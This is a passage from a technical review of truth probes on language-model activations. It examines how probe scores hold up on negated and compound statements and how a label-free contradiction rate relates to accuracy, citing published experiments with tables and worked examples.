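Even with perfectly clear sentences, scores can break the rules because they are all too high or too low. Suppose that A is true and B is false, and the probe starts with coherent scores. On a new dataset, the total θ·x + b rises by 2 for every sentence:

| Sentence | Truth | Original score | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| not A | false | 0.40 | 0.83 |
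| B | false | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| A and B | false | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| A or B | true | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Before the shift, both sides of the sum rule equalled 1. After it, the two compounds add up to 1.27 and the two parts to 1.75, so the rule fails. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe also classifies both A and "not A" as true. Yet both true sentences still score above all three false ones, so the AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.88 would classify all five correctly.

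Real probes can also rank statements better while their calibration gets worse. Bao and colleagues tested probes on question answering and summaries. In a few cases, adding worked examples to the prompt improved the probe's accuracy but made its scores match the actual share of true answers less well. They suspect overconfidence is the cause.

The order-based checks are a useful control here. They find no violations, because "A and B" still scores below both of its parts and "A or B" above both. Negation pairs offer another control. Exactly half of the sentences in a set of complete pairs are always true, so the researcher can set the threshold at the median score without any labels and recalculate V. If V falls from 0.40 to 0.02, most of the contradictions came from the threshold and were a false alarm for someone who only needs a ranking. But a person who uses the probe at its original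 threshold of 0.5 will still get the wrong verdicts, so both values of V are worth reporting.

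## What probes did on negated statements

Researchers who tested probes on negated statements mostly used labels to measure accuracy or AUROC, and few compared the scores for a statement and its negation. Their results still limit how consistent a probe can be, because V is at least the gap between the probe's accuracy on affirmative statements and its accuracy on their negations.

### The first failures

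Azaria and Mitchell tested their 2023 probe on topics absent from its training data, but their datasets contained few negations. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probe, a small neural network, for Meta's LLaMA 30b. They used about 16,000 labelled statements on seven subjects, such as animals, companies and scientific facts. The probes used activations from layers 52, 56 and 60 of the model's 60, taken at the last word before the full stop. For each test, Levinstein and Herrmann trained ten probes and kept the most accurate.

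They then negated some of the scientific facts and company statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy, measured with labels. The probes in the first two results columns were trained without negations or any statements from the dataset they were tested on. The probes in the last column were trained on every affirmative dataset, plus negations from the other subject.

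| Test data and layer | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, layer 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| Facts, layer 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Facts, layer 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies, layer 52 | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |
| Companies, layer 56 | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| Companies, layer 60 | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so five of the six probes without negations in training did worse than guessing.

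Levinstein and Herrmann did not compute V, but their accuracies put bounds on it. On facts at layer 56, the two accuracies were 82.1% and 37.3%. Assuming that the negated facts were typical of the whole set, the probe was right about both statements in at least 19.4% of pairs, so V was at most 80.6%. V was also at least 44.8%, the gap between the two accuracies, so a check without labels would have given a clear warning.

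The result in the last column is more surprising. The training data now included the affirmative version of every test statement and hundreds of negations on another subject, yet accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in even slightly different data. However, only about 3% of the training statements for that test were negations (550 of roughly 16,600), so a probe could classify almost all of its training data correctly even if it got every negation wrong.

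### Consistent scores at chance accuracy

Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS probes on pairs of statements and their negations. These probes had consistent scores but were hardly more accurate than guessing:

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy (with labels) | Average score, affirmative | Average score, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
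| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |

The loss can be computed without labels, and it sets an upper limit on V. If a probe accepts both statements in a pair or rejects both, the loss for that pair is at least 0.125, the value for scores of 0.5 and 0.25. With an average loss of 0.003, a probe can therefore contradict itself on at most about 2% of the pairs. The limit is about 7% for layer 60 and about 10% for layer 52, so all three probes would have done well on the negation check.

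The average scores show that the probe had learned to detect negation at layers 56 and 60. At those layers, it gave nearly every affirmative statement a score close to 1 and nearly every negation a score close to 0, although only about half of each group was true. At layer 52 it had learned some other feature, which was no better for telling true from false.

Levinstein and Herrmann normalised the two groups separately, which should prevent this in a linear probe. But the probes in the table had a hidden layer of 100 units, which could pick up other differences between the groups.

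Testing compounds of affirmative statements would not expose a probe like this either. It would presumably accept "A", "B", "A and B" and "A or B", which is consistent because all four would be true if every affirmative statement were true. "A or not B" would also be true in that case, but the probe might reject it because it contains "not". An easier test is to count how many affirmative statements the probe accepts. If it accepts 99% of a varied set that nobody selected for truth, something is probably wrong.

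### Two directions in the activations

The probes without negations in training often did worse than chance on negations, so they must have been using something that partly reverses when a sentence contains "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, identified two directions that can explain this. They took statements on six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary, inserted "not" to make a negated version of each, and recorded the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They approximated each activation as

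x ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ s t_P

μ is the average activation for that topic and sentence form. τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vectors t_G and t_P are the same for all topics, and Bürger and colleagues fitted them by least squares, using the labels.

The general direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does so only when the statement is affirmative. With "not" in the sentence, it points the opposite way, towards the false statements. On topics left out of the fit, classifying along t_G gave high accuracy for both kinds of statement, while classifying along t_P gave high accuracy for affirmative statements and close to zero for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found the same structure in Gemma-7B-Instruct, LLaMA2-13B-chat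 and the base version of Llama-3-8B.

A linear probe's response to these directions depends on two numbers, g = θ·t_G and h = θ·t_P. Leaving out μ and the intercept b, the total for a statement is τg + τsh. The table works this out for a probe with g = 1 and h = 2:

| Statement | Total | Value | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True affirmative | g + h | 3 | 0.95 | true |
| Its negation (false) | h − g | 1 | 0.73 | true |
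| False affirmative | −g − h | −3 | 0.05 | false |
| Its negation (true) | g − h | −1 | 0.27 | false |

This probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negation incorrectly. It classifies both statements in a pair as true when the affirmative one is true, and both as false when the affirmative one is false, so V is 100%. The same happens whenever g is positive and h is larger than g. If h is zero or positive but smaller than g, all four verdicts are right and V is zero. Real activations scatter around these values, so V would change gradually as h rises past g instead of jumping from 0 to 100%.

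The problem can't be detected from affirmative training data, because the scores for affirmative statements depend only on g + h. A probe with g = 2 and h = 1 would give those statements the same scores. Which of the two probes a researcher gets depends on the fitting method and the model.

The mass-mean probe makes this easy to see. Fitted to affirmative statements, it subtracts the average false activation, μ − t_G − t_P, from the average true one, μ + t_G + t_P, which gives θ = 2(t_G + t_P). Then

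h − g = 2(|t_P|² − |t_G|²)

so the probe fails on negations exactly when t_P is longer than t_G. If half of the training statements are negations, the contributions from t_P cancel and θ = 2t_G. More generally, if a share ν of the training statements are negations, and half the statements of each kind are true,

θ = 2[t_G + (1 − 2ν)t_P]

With 3% negations, as in Levinstein and Herrmann's second test on facts, a mass-mean probe would keep about 93% of t_P. Their probes were neural networks, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly, but it suggests why adding so few negations might not have helped much.

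Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tests this condition on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The direction from false to true is proportional to t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones. The dot product of those two vectors is |t_G|² − |t_P|², which is negative when t_P is longer than t_G. Vicidomini measured a cosine of −0.415 between the two directions. A direction fitted to affirmative statements should therefore rank negated ones backwards, and it did, with an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the same negated facts. Vicidomini computed all three AUROCs on labelled facts held out of the fit.

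Training on both affirmative and negated statements usually fixes the problem. Bürger and colleagues fitted probes to equal numbers of each on five topics and tested them on the sixth. Logistic regression averaged 94.5% accuracy. Their own method, which uses t_G and a second direction that adjusts the threshold for negated statements, averaged 93.9%, and CCS averaged 82.3%. If the test statements formed complete pairs, the accuracy bound implies that V averaged at most 11% for logistic regression and 35% for CCS.

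CCS did far better here than in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments. This later experiment used a newer model, an earlier layer and more topics, and there is no way to tell which of these differences mattered. The accuracy of CCS also had a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points across training runs, much higher than for the other two methods.

The general direction also seems to work in larger and newer models. *Social Priors* (2026) reports fitting it on Qwen3-32B with four sets of 354 statements: cities, Spanish translations, and the negations of both. AUROC was 1.0 among the affirmative statements and also among the negated ones. On 200 other statements, the same direction had an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 in each of 15 models, including fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B.

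Those results are impressive, but an AUROC computed separately for each kind of sentence can't rule out contradictions. It would stay the same if the word "not" raised the score of every negated sentence by the same large amount. V would detect such a shift because it applies one threshold to both members of each pair.

### Is the model or the probe at fault?

Bao and colleagues dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's explanation, arguing that the inconsistency lies in the language model and that a simple probe works on negations if the model represents truth consistently. To test this, they fitted four kinds of probe to affirmative statements on each of the six topics Bürger and colleagues had used, then applied them to negated statements on the same topic. The probes were logistic regression, mass-mean, a neural network and a support vector machine, which uses the boundary that leaves the widest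 gap between true and false statements.

| Model | Topics on which probes beat chance |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and Instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-chat upwards, the four kinds of probe performed about equally well, which supports the view that the model matters more than the probe's design. Bao and colleagues also checked that the probes weren't creating the truth direction. AUROC for statements about animals was between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, compared with 1.0 with the trained weights.

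The test for success was lenient, though. Bao and colleagues counted a topic as a success if the AUROC on negated statements was above 0.5, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass. A probe that is right about every affirmative statement and 60% of the negations has a V of 40% but could still pass. They did not compare paired scores, so success on all six topics does not show that the probes on the largest model were consistent.

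The test also treats an AUROC of 0.49 (close to guessing) and an AUROC of 0.05 (an almost complete inversion) as the same failure. An inversion is consistent with the two-direction model, and it can happen even when another probe would classify both affirmative and negated statements correctly.

Bao and colleagues are right that the model's geometry matters, because it determines whether a probe fitted only to affirmative statements will carry over to negations. But a probe's failure to carry over doesn't mean the model lacks a consistent representation of truth. Bürger and colleagues found a general truth direction in LLaMA2-13B-chat, a model on which Bao and colleagues' probes failed on two topics. Laubrock found that probes could separate true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model tested, including several base models that did not use this information in their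 answers.

How well a probe handles negation also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes to affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on labelled negated statements. At layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, the probes worked well on both.

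Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations t_P and t_G each explained. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and by layer 16 t_G explained more. The formula for mass-mean probes predicts this, since a longer direction explains more of the variation. They conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions.

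Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 of the Instruct version. If the balance between t_P and t_G in those models is similar to that in Llama-3-8B, Bao and colleagues tested their probes close to the point where the two directions have equal length. Small differences between topics could then decide whether a probe passed, which might be why it passed on four topics out of six. Some of the model's apparent weakness could come from the choice of layer.

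Probes on later layers don't always work, however. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in the last nine layers of LLaMA 30b. LLaMA 30b is a base model, while Poulis and colleagues tested only models trained as assistants, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

The token position may matter too. In Laubrock's experiments, assistant training corrected the base models' poor answers about negated statements. When Laubrock swapped internal states between base models and their trained versions, the states at positions after the statement carried this improvement by the middle of the network. Many truth probes read the activation at the statement's full stop, so they might miss such a change.

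Another reason not to infer too much from failures with "not" comes from *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which studied Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Open-weight models often answered questions with negation wrongly even though some of their internal components processed it correctly. Attention in the late layers favoured simple shortcuts, and accuracy rose greatly when Zhou and colleagues disabled the attention modules responsible. They checked the models' answers against the correct ones and did not test truth probes. But if a model can process a negation correctly and still answer wrongly, a probe may also miss information that the model contains.

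### Consistency after a negated premise

Schouten and colleagues measured consistency directly, without labels, but they negated the premise rather than the hypothesis that the probe scored. They showed a model a premise followed by a hypothesis and measured how the probe's score for the hypothesis changed when they altered the premise. In one example, the premise describes a picture of children playing in water, and the hypothesis is that the children are wet. The prompt calls the premise either "correct" or "incorrect".

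They used two datasets. SNLI contains descriptions of pictures that the model can't see, and EntailmentBank contains school-level science questions. For each hypothesis H they computed four scores:

- with no premise
- after an affirmed premise
- after a negated premise
- after an irrelevant premise, which was either random characters or a sentence unrelated to H

A law of probability connects the first three. Let Q be the premise. Then

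p(H) = p(Q)·p(H given Q) + p(not Q)·p(H given not Q)

The left side is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, so it must lie between them. If learning that Q is true makes H more likely, learning that Q is false can't also make H more likely. An irrelevant premise should leave the score about the same.

Schouten and colleagues divided each error by the effect of the affirmed premise. Suppose a hypothesis scores 0.5 on its own, 0.9 after the affirmed premise and 0.7 after the negated one. The affirmed premise raises the score by 0.4 and the negated one by 0.2, so the error is 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. If the negated premise had lowered the score, the error would have been zero.

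The table gives the average errors, excluding extreme values, for logistic probes on Llama-2-7B, each at its most accurate layer. Only the last column uses labels.

| Dataset and training data | Random characters | Unrelated premise | Negated premise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, no premises | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 93% |
| EntailmentBank, affirmed premises | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 96% |
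| SNLI, no premises | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 84% |
| SNLI, affirmed premises | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 94% |

An error of 1.04 means that a string of random characters changed the score about as much as the real premise did. Including premises in the training data roughly halved this error, but irrelevant text still had a large effect.

The datasets differ most in the column for negated premises. The errors were small on EntailmentBank, but on SNLI, calling a picture's description incorrect moved the score nearly 80% as far as calling it correct, and in the same direction. For the probe trained without premises, hypotheses that followed from the premise scored an average of 0.67 after the affirmed premise and 0.71 after the negated one. The model may have responded more to the topic of the description than to the word "incorrect". But people may also take an incorrect description as a hint about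 what is in the picture, because such descriptions are often wrong about only one detail.

Schouten and colleagues also consider a model that uses its own assessment of the premise and ignores the prompt's. For such a model, the hypothesis should score the same whether the prompt presents the premise as correct or incorrect, so they measure the difference as a fourth error. No probe can have zero error on both this measure and the previous one. A high error on one of them may therefore reflect how the model treats claims in its prompt rather than a fault in the probe. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, an open model, the instruction-tuned version was more sensitive than the base version to whether the prompt presented the premise as correct.

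These measurements don't include V for the hypotheses themselves, because Schouten and colleagues use averaged scores, which can't fail the negation check.

Low consistency errors also did not reliably indicate high accuracy. For each method, Schouten and colleagues compared the most accurate layer with the layer that ranked best on the consistency errors. For logistic probes trained with affirmed premises on SNLI, choosing the most consistent layer reduced accuracy from 94% to 93%. For logistic probes trained without premises, accuracy fell from 84% to 73%. They also tested a variant of CCS that looks for a boundary across which the activations of a statement and its negation are mirror images. Trained with affirmed premises, it was 88% accurate on SNLI at its most accurate layer and 54% at its most consistent one.

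## What probes did on conjunctions and disjunctions

Probes fitted to simple statements usually beat chance on conjunctions and disjunctions. But most of the experiments measured only accuracy or AUROC on the compounds, and did not check coherence by comparing the score for "A and B" with the scores for A and B. The closest comparison showed small violations almost everywhere, though it used sentences of the form "Given A, B" and scored them with a separate probe.

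### Accuracy on unseen compounds

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark joined simple statements about cities into compound statements to test whether truth directions would generalise to them. According to Bürger and colleagues' summary of the results, a linear probe trained on affirmative and negated statements about one topic also worked on types of statement that were not in its training data.

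Bürger and colleagues then built compounds for all six of their own topics. The conjunctions begin "It is the case both that", and the disjunctions have a different wording for each topic. One says that Malacca is either in Malaysia or in Vietnam. The probes again learned from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, with no compounds. The table gives their accuracy on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with conjunctions and disjunctions combined:

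| Method | Simple statements, new topics | Compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bürger and colleagues' own method | 93.9% | 75.1% |
| Logistic regression | 94.5% | 70.2% |
| CCS | 82.3% | 69.7% |

These figures imply some contradictions. If a probe is right about both parts and wrong about the compound, its three verdicts are inconsistent. The share of such cases is at least the error rate on compounds minus the error rates on the two parts. If the probes were as accurate on the parts as on simple statements about new topics, their verdicts on compounds and parts were inconsistent in at least 13% of cases for Bürger and colleagues' method and at least 19% for logistic regression. The real minimum is probably higher, because these probes were trained on the same topics and so probably made fewer errors on the parts. For CCS, the error rates on the parts are too high for the calculation to give a minimum.

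Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the threshold. Bürger and colleagues found that activations spread out less along the general truth direction as sentences get longer, and that different kinds of sentence need different thresholds. To compensate, they multiply the position along that direction by the square root of the number of tokens. AUROC on the compounds improved when they added negated statements to the training data, but adding compounds as well helped only marginally.

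Bao and colleagues used the same data to test their four kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the probes on all the simple statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions of the affirmative ones, so the training data covered every fact in the test. All four probes had an AUROC above 0.5 on both conjunctions and disjunctions for all six topics. The probes did notably worse on disjunctions than on conjunctions for animals, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary.

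A probe can meet that standard while ignoring half of the sentence. Bürger and colleagues drew the parts of each conjunction independently and made each one true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so that half of the conjunctions would be true. A probe that used only the second part would classify every true conjunction correctly and err only when the second part was true and the first false, which happens in 21% of cases. Its accuracy would be 79% and its AUROC 0.79. For disjunctions like the one about Malacca, where at most one part can be true, the same probe would have an AUROC of 0.75 if the true part came second half the time.

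### CCS on compound answers

Another experiment tested CCS on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. A researcher joined pairs of answers to the same question and asked whether the correct answer was "both" of them or either of them. The test set had 1,634 simple items, 1,564 conjunctions and 1,591 disjunctions. About half the items in each group were correct. The probes used a middle layer of each of two 70-billion-parameter Meta models.

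| Model and test data | CCS trained on simple answers | CCS trained on the same kind as the test | Logistic regression, same kind | Random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, simple | 75.9% | 75.9% | 97.9% | 60.2% |
| Llama 2, conjunctions | 74.8% | 61.7% | 97.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama 2, disjunctions | 63.8% | 61.5% | 97.2% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3, simple | 75.9% | 75.9% | 97.7% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3, conjunctions | 75.0% | 75.2% | 97.2% | 57.3% |
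| Llama 3, disjunctions | 61.0% | 60.0% | 96.9% | 55.1% |

The random probes score above 50%, presumably because the scale can be read two ways and only the better reading counts. The CCS probes trained on simple answers beat the random probes by only about 6 to 7 percentage points on disjunctions, but they lost almost nothing on conjunctions. On Llama 2, they even scored 13 points higher on conjunctions than CCS probes trained on conjunctions.

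With labels, logistic regression recovers nearly all the answers, including those to disjunctions. Each probe was trained on the same kind of sentence it was tested on, so the 97% figures come from three different probes. They don't measure whether any one probe would score a compound sentence consistently with its parts.

The researcher also checked whether the probes got the same questions right, counting a question as right only if a probe classified all of its items correctly. On Llama 2, of the questions that CCS probes trained on simple answers got right, probes trained on conjunctions also got an average of 36% right, and those trained on disjunctions got 32%. On Llama 3, the shares were 78% and 51%.

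There were about two items per question, so a probe with 62% accuracy and unrelated errors would get both right for about 38% of questions. The Llama 2 probes did no better than that, which suggests that training on compounds led CCS to different features. The Llama 3 figures are higher than the 57% and 36% that the same calculation gives, but they come from six probes of each kind, and results varied widely between probes.

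### Why accuracy does not settle coherence

Two probes can have the same accuracy on each kind of statement but differ in how often their verdicts are consistent. Suppose both are right about 90% of the A statements, 90% of the B statements and 90% of the conjunctions. If the first probe's errors all fall in the same triples, it could reject A, B and "A and B" whenever it is wrong, which is consistent. If each of the second probe's errors falls in a different triple, up to 30% of the triples could have inconsistent verdicts.

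A probe's scores can be incoherent even when it ranks every compound correctly. For example, a probe might give 0.9 to true simple statements, 0.1 to false ones, and the average of its parts to every compound. Its score would then measure how much of the sentence is true, regardless of whether "and" or "or" joins the parts.

| Parts | Score for either compound | Allowed for "A and B" | Allowed for "A or B" |
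|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.9 to 1 |
| One true | 0.5 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Neither true | 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

The AUROC is 1 for both conjunctions and disjunctions, because true conjunctions get 0.9 and false ones get 0.5 or less, while true disjunctions get at least 0.5 and false ones get 0.1. But when exactly one part is true, the conjunction's score is 0.4 too high and the disjunction's is 0.4 too low. These errors cancel when the two scores are added, so the sum rule doesn't detect them.

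No single threshold lets this probe classify all conjunctions and all disjunctions correctly, so the choice of threshold decides which kind of compound looks harder. At a threshold of 0.6, the probe classifies every conjunction correctly but rejects every disjunction with only one true part. At 0.4, it classifies every disjunction correctly but accepts conjunctions with only one true part.

Averages over a dataset can also hide the problem. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) proves that calibrated scores must be coherent on average, so a probe that gives "A and B" a higher average score than A must be miscalibrated on at least one of them. With Bürger and colleagues' mix of conjunctions, the averaging probe has a mean score of 0.67 for both A and "A and B", so it passes this comparison even though it breaks the conjunction rule in 41% of individual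 cases.

### Consistency built into the probe

In *Probing LLMs for logical reasoning*, Manigrasso, Schouten and colleagues (2024) tested conjunctions of statements that follow from one another. They trained a probe on statements about named animals, such as "Gordon is a German Shepherd" and "German Shepherd is a Carnivore". At test time, they gave the language model sentences that joined two such facts, for example that Gordon is a German Shepherd and that he is carnivorous.

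The probe first extracts the subject, verb and object of each part of the joined sentence from the activations. Small neural networks then score separate claims, such as which animal the sentence names and which class it belongs to. Fuzzy logic, which extends "and" and "or" to values between 0 and 1, combines these scores into one for the whole sentence.

At layer 24 of OpenLLaMA-7B, the score was 0.79 for the animal's class, 0.99 for its broader class and 0.74 for the full conjunction. With shuffled training labels, the conjunction scored 0.00, so the activations contained the necessary information. But the probe uses a fuzzy "and", which never exceeds its lowest input, so it can't break the conjunction rule whatever the model represents, just as averaged scores can't fail the negation check.

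Manigrasso and colleagues also ran a test that the probe could fail. They used FrameNet, a database of sentences annotated with the kinds of situation they describe, to check whether probes followed rules such as "a hostile encounter involves emotions". OpenLLaMA's probes satisfied these rules to a degree of 0.96, and probes trained on random features reached 0.94. A rule of the form "if X, then Y" counts as satisfied whenever the probe rejects X, so random guessing gets 0.75. For BERT-large, the other model, the rules held best at layer 12, while the probes were most accurate at layer 8.

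### The closest test of coherence

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) compared probe scores for combined sentences with scores for their parts. They used Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three-way probe and the same datasets on cities, medicines and word definitions to test 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

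The combined sentences have the form "Given x, P". If x is true, or neither true nor false, the sentence has the same truth value as P. If x is false, the sentence is neither true nor false. It is therefore true only when P is true and x is not false, which makes it a kind of conjunction. The sentence can't be more likely than P to be true, or more likely than P to be false. Two more rules limit the probability of "neither".

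The test covered nearly 30 million pairs in which the probe accepted P and did not reject x. In every combination of model and dataset, at most 0.21% of pairs obeyed all four rules exactly. The rules allow very little variation in these pairs, so a small error is enough to break one. For example, if x has a 0.01 probability of being false, the combined sentence's probability of "neither" must be at least P's and at most 0.01 higher.

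The distance from coherence is more informative. For each pair, Dies and colleagues found the nearest coherent set of nine probabilities (three each for P, x and the combined sentence) and calculated the root-mean-square change needed to reach it. The typical model's median was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word definitions. The earlier worked example with five scores has a distance of 0.12 by the same measure. Because the distance averages over nine numbers, it can be small even when one sentence has a large error. For example, a distance of 0.062 could mean that 0.13 of probability has to move from "true" to "neither" in one sentence, with no other changes.

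These results describe agreement between two probes, one trained on single statements and the other on 6,750 combined sentences labelled using the truth table for "Given x, P". The second probe therefore had labelled examples of how the combination should behave. A single probe trained only on simple statements and then applied to compounds would not have these examples, so it could well be less coherent. Mass-mean probes were further from coherence than the main probes.

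Dies and colleagues also trained a probe on ordinary conjunctions to predict the truth values of both parts. The probe assigned different probabilities to "x and P" and "P and x", which also violates logical consistency.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) apply the requirements Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for belief-like representations. They fit linear probes to whole-layer activations and to individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, and shifting activations along the probe directions reliably changed their behavior. Coherence was only "moderate across models".

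They measured coherence with calibrated probes and by testing probes across datasets. Transfer between datasets differs from agreement between a compound and its parts, as the averaging probe shows, so "moderate" can't be converted into a rate of violations or compared with the distances that Dies and colleagues measured.

### Why disjunctions might be harder

The TruthfulQA researcher blames the two meanings of "or". This explanation is plausible for TruthfulQA because a question can have several correct answers, so both parts of a disjunction may be true. Logistic regression's 97% accuracy doesn't rule it out, since a probe trained with labels can learn whichever meaning the labels follow. Measuring accuracy separately on disjunctions with one correct part and those with two would help settle the question.

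However, ambiguity is a poor explanation for Bao and colleagues' results, since Malacca can't be in both Malaysia and Vietnam. If the disjunctions on the other topics also join claims that can't both be true, the gap must have another cause.

Disjunctions of plain facts are probably rare in ordinary text, since someone who knows that Malacca is in Malaysia has little reason to add "or in Vietnam". The models may therefore have seen fewer of them in training, although conjunctions worded "It is the case both that" are also uncommon. A lack of disjunctions in the probe's own training data is a less likely cause. CCS did no better on disjunctions after training on them, and Bürger and colleagues gained little from adding compound statements to their training data.

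The mix of true and false parts could also make conjunctions easier to classify than disjunctions. In Bürger and colleagues' data, all the parts of a true conjunction are true, compared with an average of 41% in a false one. If disjunctions have at most one true part, half the parts of a true disjunction are true and none of the parts of a false one are. A noisy probe that measured how much of a sentence is true would therefore have a larger gap to detect in conjunctions (59 percentage points) than in disjunctions (50). Balancing the number of true and false compounds doesn't remove this difference.

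Bao and colleagues suggest that Llama-3.1-8B itself has more trouble interpreting disjunctions. Answers from Jev, the commercial model that Li and colleagues tested, offer some indirect support. Exactly one of three labels applied to each item, so the probability of "label 1 or label 2" should have equaled the sum of the two labels' probabilities. Jev's probabilities averaged 0.380 for single labels and 0.624 for disjunctions, 0.136 below the expected sum of 0.760. "Or" was not ambiguous in these questions either. But much of the shortfall arose because Jev gave single labels too high a probability. Its average for disjunctions was only 0.043 below the correct value of 0.667.

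The model's reasoning is a weaker explanation for the CCS results. Logistic regression classified 97% of disjunctions correctly from the same two models, so CCS missed information that was mostly available. For Bao and colleagues' results, the mix of true and false parts remains a serious alternative explanation. Comparing disjunctions and conjunctions that each have exactly one true part could test it. A probe that tracks whether the whole sentence is true should score the disjunctions higher, while one that tracks the share of true parts would score both about the same.

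## Whether violations predicted accuracy loss on new datasets

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether a truth probe's violations predict how much accuracy it loses on new datasets. Consistency and accuracy don't always go together. Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes had very low losses but were at most 57% accurate, while Mendozza and Søgaard found strong accuracy but only moderate coherence in large models. These results rule out a perfect link, but violations could still be a useful warning if they usually rise when accuracy falls.

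### The direct test

Researchers would fit many probes, using several methods, language models and kinds of statement. They would then freeze each probe's θ, b and threshold and score datasets not used in the fitting. They would first calculate V and the other violations without labels, then use labels to measure accuracy and check whether the probes lost the most accuracy on the datasets with the most violations.

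The mathematics doesn't settle what they would find. This table shows four things that could happen to a probe that was 95% accurate on its original data:

| On the new dataset | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe still works | 95% | 95% | 0–10% |
| It fails only on negations | 95% | 5% | 90–100% |
| It guesses | 50% | 50% | About 50% if errors are independent |
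| It is inverted | 5% | 5% | 0–10% |

V ranks these datasets badly for someone who only needs to score affirmative statements. It is highest where the probe still works on those statements, and it is as low for an inverted probe as for a good one. But V could predict accuracy loss well if most real collapses look like guessing, so its usefulness depends on how common each kind of failure is.

The result also depends on which accuracy the researchers try to predict. Suppose a probe is always right about affirmative statements, while its accuracy on negations varies from 50% to 100% across datasets. V equals the error rate on negations, so it predicts average accuracy perfectly, even though accuracy on affirmative statements never changes. Some of the correlation between V and average accuracy follows from arithmetic, because average accuracy can't exceed 1 − V/2. Predicting accuracy on affirmative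 statements alone is a harder and more informative test.

A probe can also do badly because the model doesn't know the facts. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on datasets where the model can be expected to have true beliefs. Fitting a second probe to part of the new dataset would help separate the two causes. It did so for the five-city lists of Poulis and colleagues, where a new probe recovered much of the lost AUROC.

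To be useful, violations would also have to predict accuracy loss better than simpler warning signs do. One such sign is a fall in mean confidence, where the confidence of each verdict is the larger of p and 1 − p. For a calibrated probe, mean confidence equals accuracy. Another is a shift in the distribution of scores. Researchers could measure this shift by comparing the shares of old and new statements that score below each possible threshold and taking the largest difference. Both signs require scores only for the statements themselves, whereas a consistency check also requires scores for negations or compounds.

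These baselines can also miss failures. If half the statements are true and the scores are symmetrical, inverting a probe changes neither its mean confidence nor its distribution of scores. A probe that tracks the wrong feature with high confidence may also look normal on both measures. If that feature doesn't follow the rules of logic, violations could reveal the failure.

The number of datasets limits how much such a test can show. Fifty probes and ten datasets give 500 results, but probes tend to fail on the same datasets, so the results are far from independent. With ten datasets, a rank correlation between average violations and average accuracy would have to exceed about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. Researchers should choose any cut-off for V on one group of datasets and test it on another.

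### Accuracy and consistency on harmful statements

In the closest experiment on probes, Sadiekh and colleagues measured both accuracy and consistency. They trained CCS probes at every layer of 16 language models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and versions of Llama 3 and Gemma.

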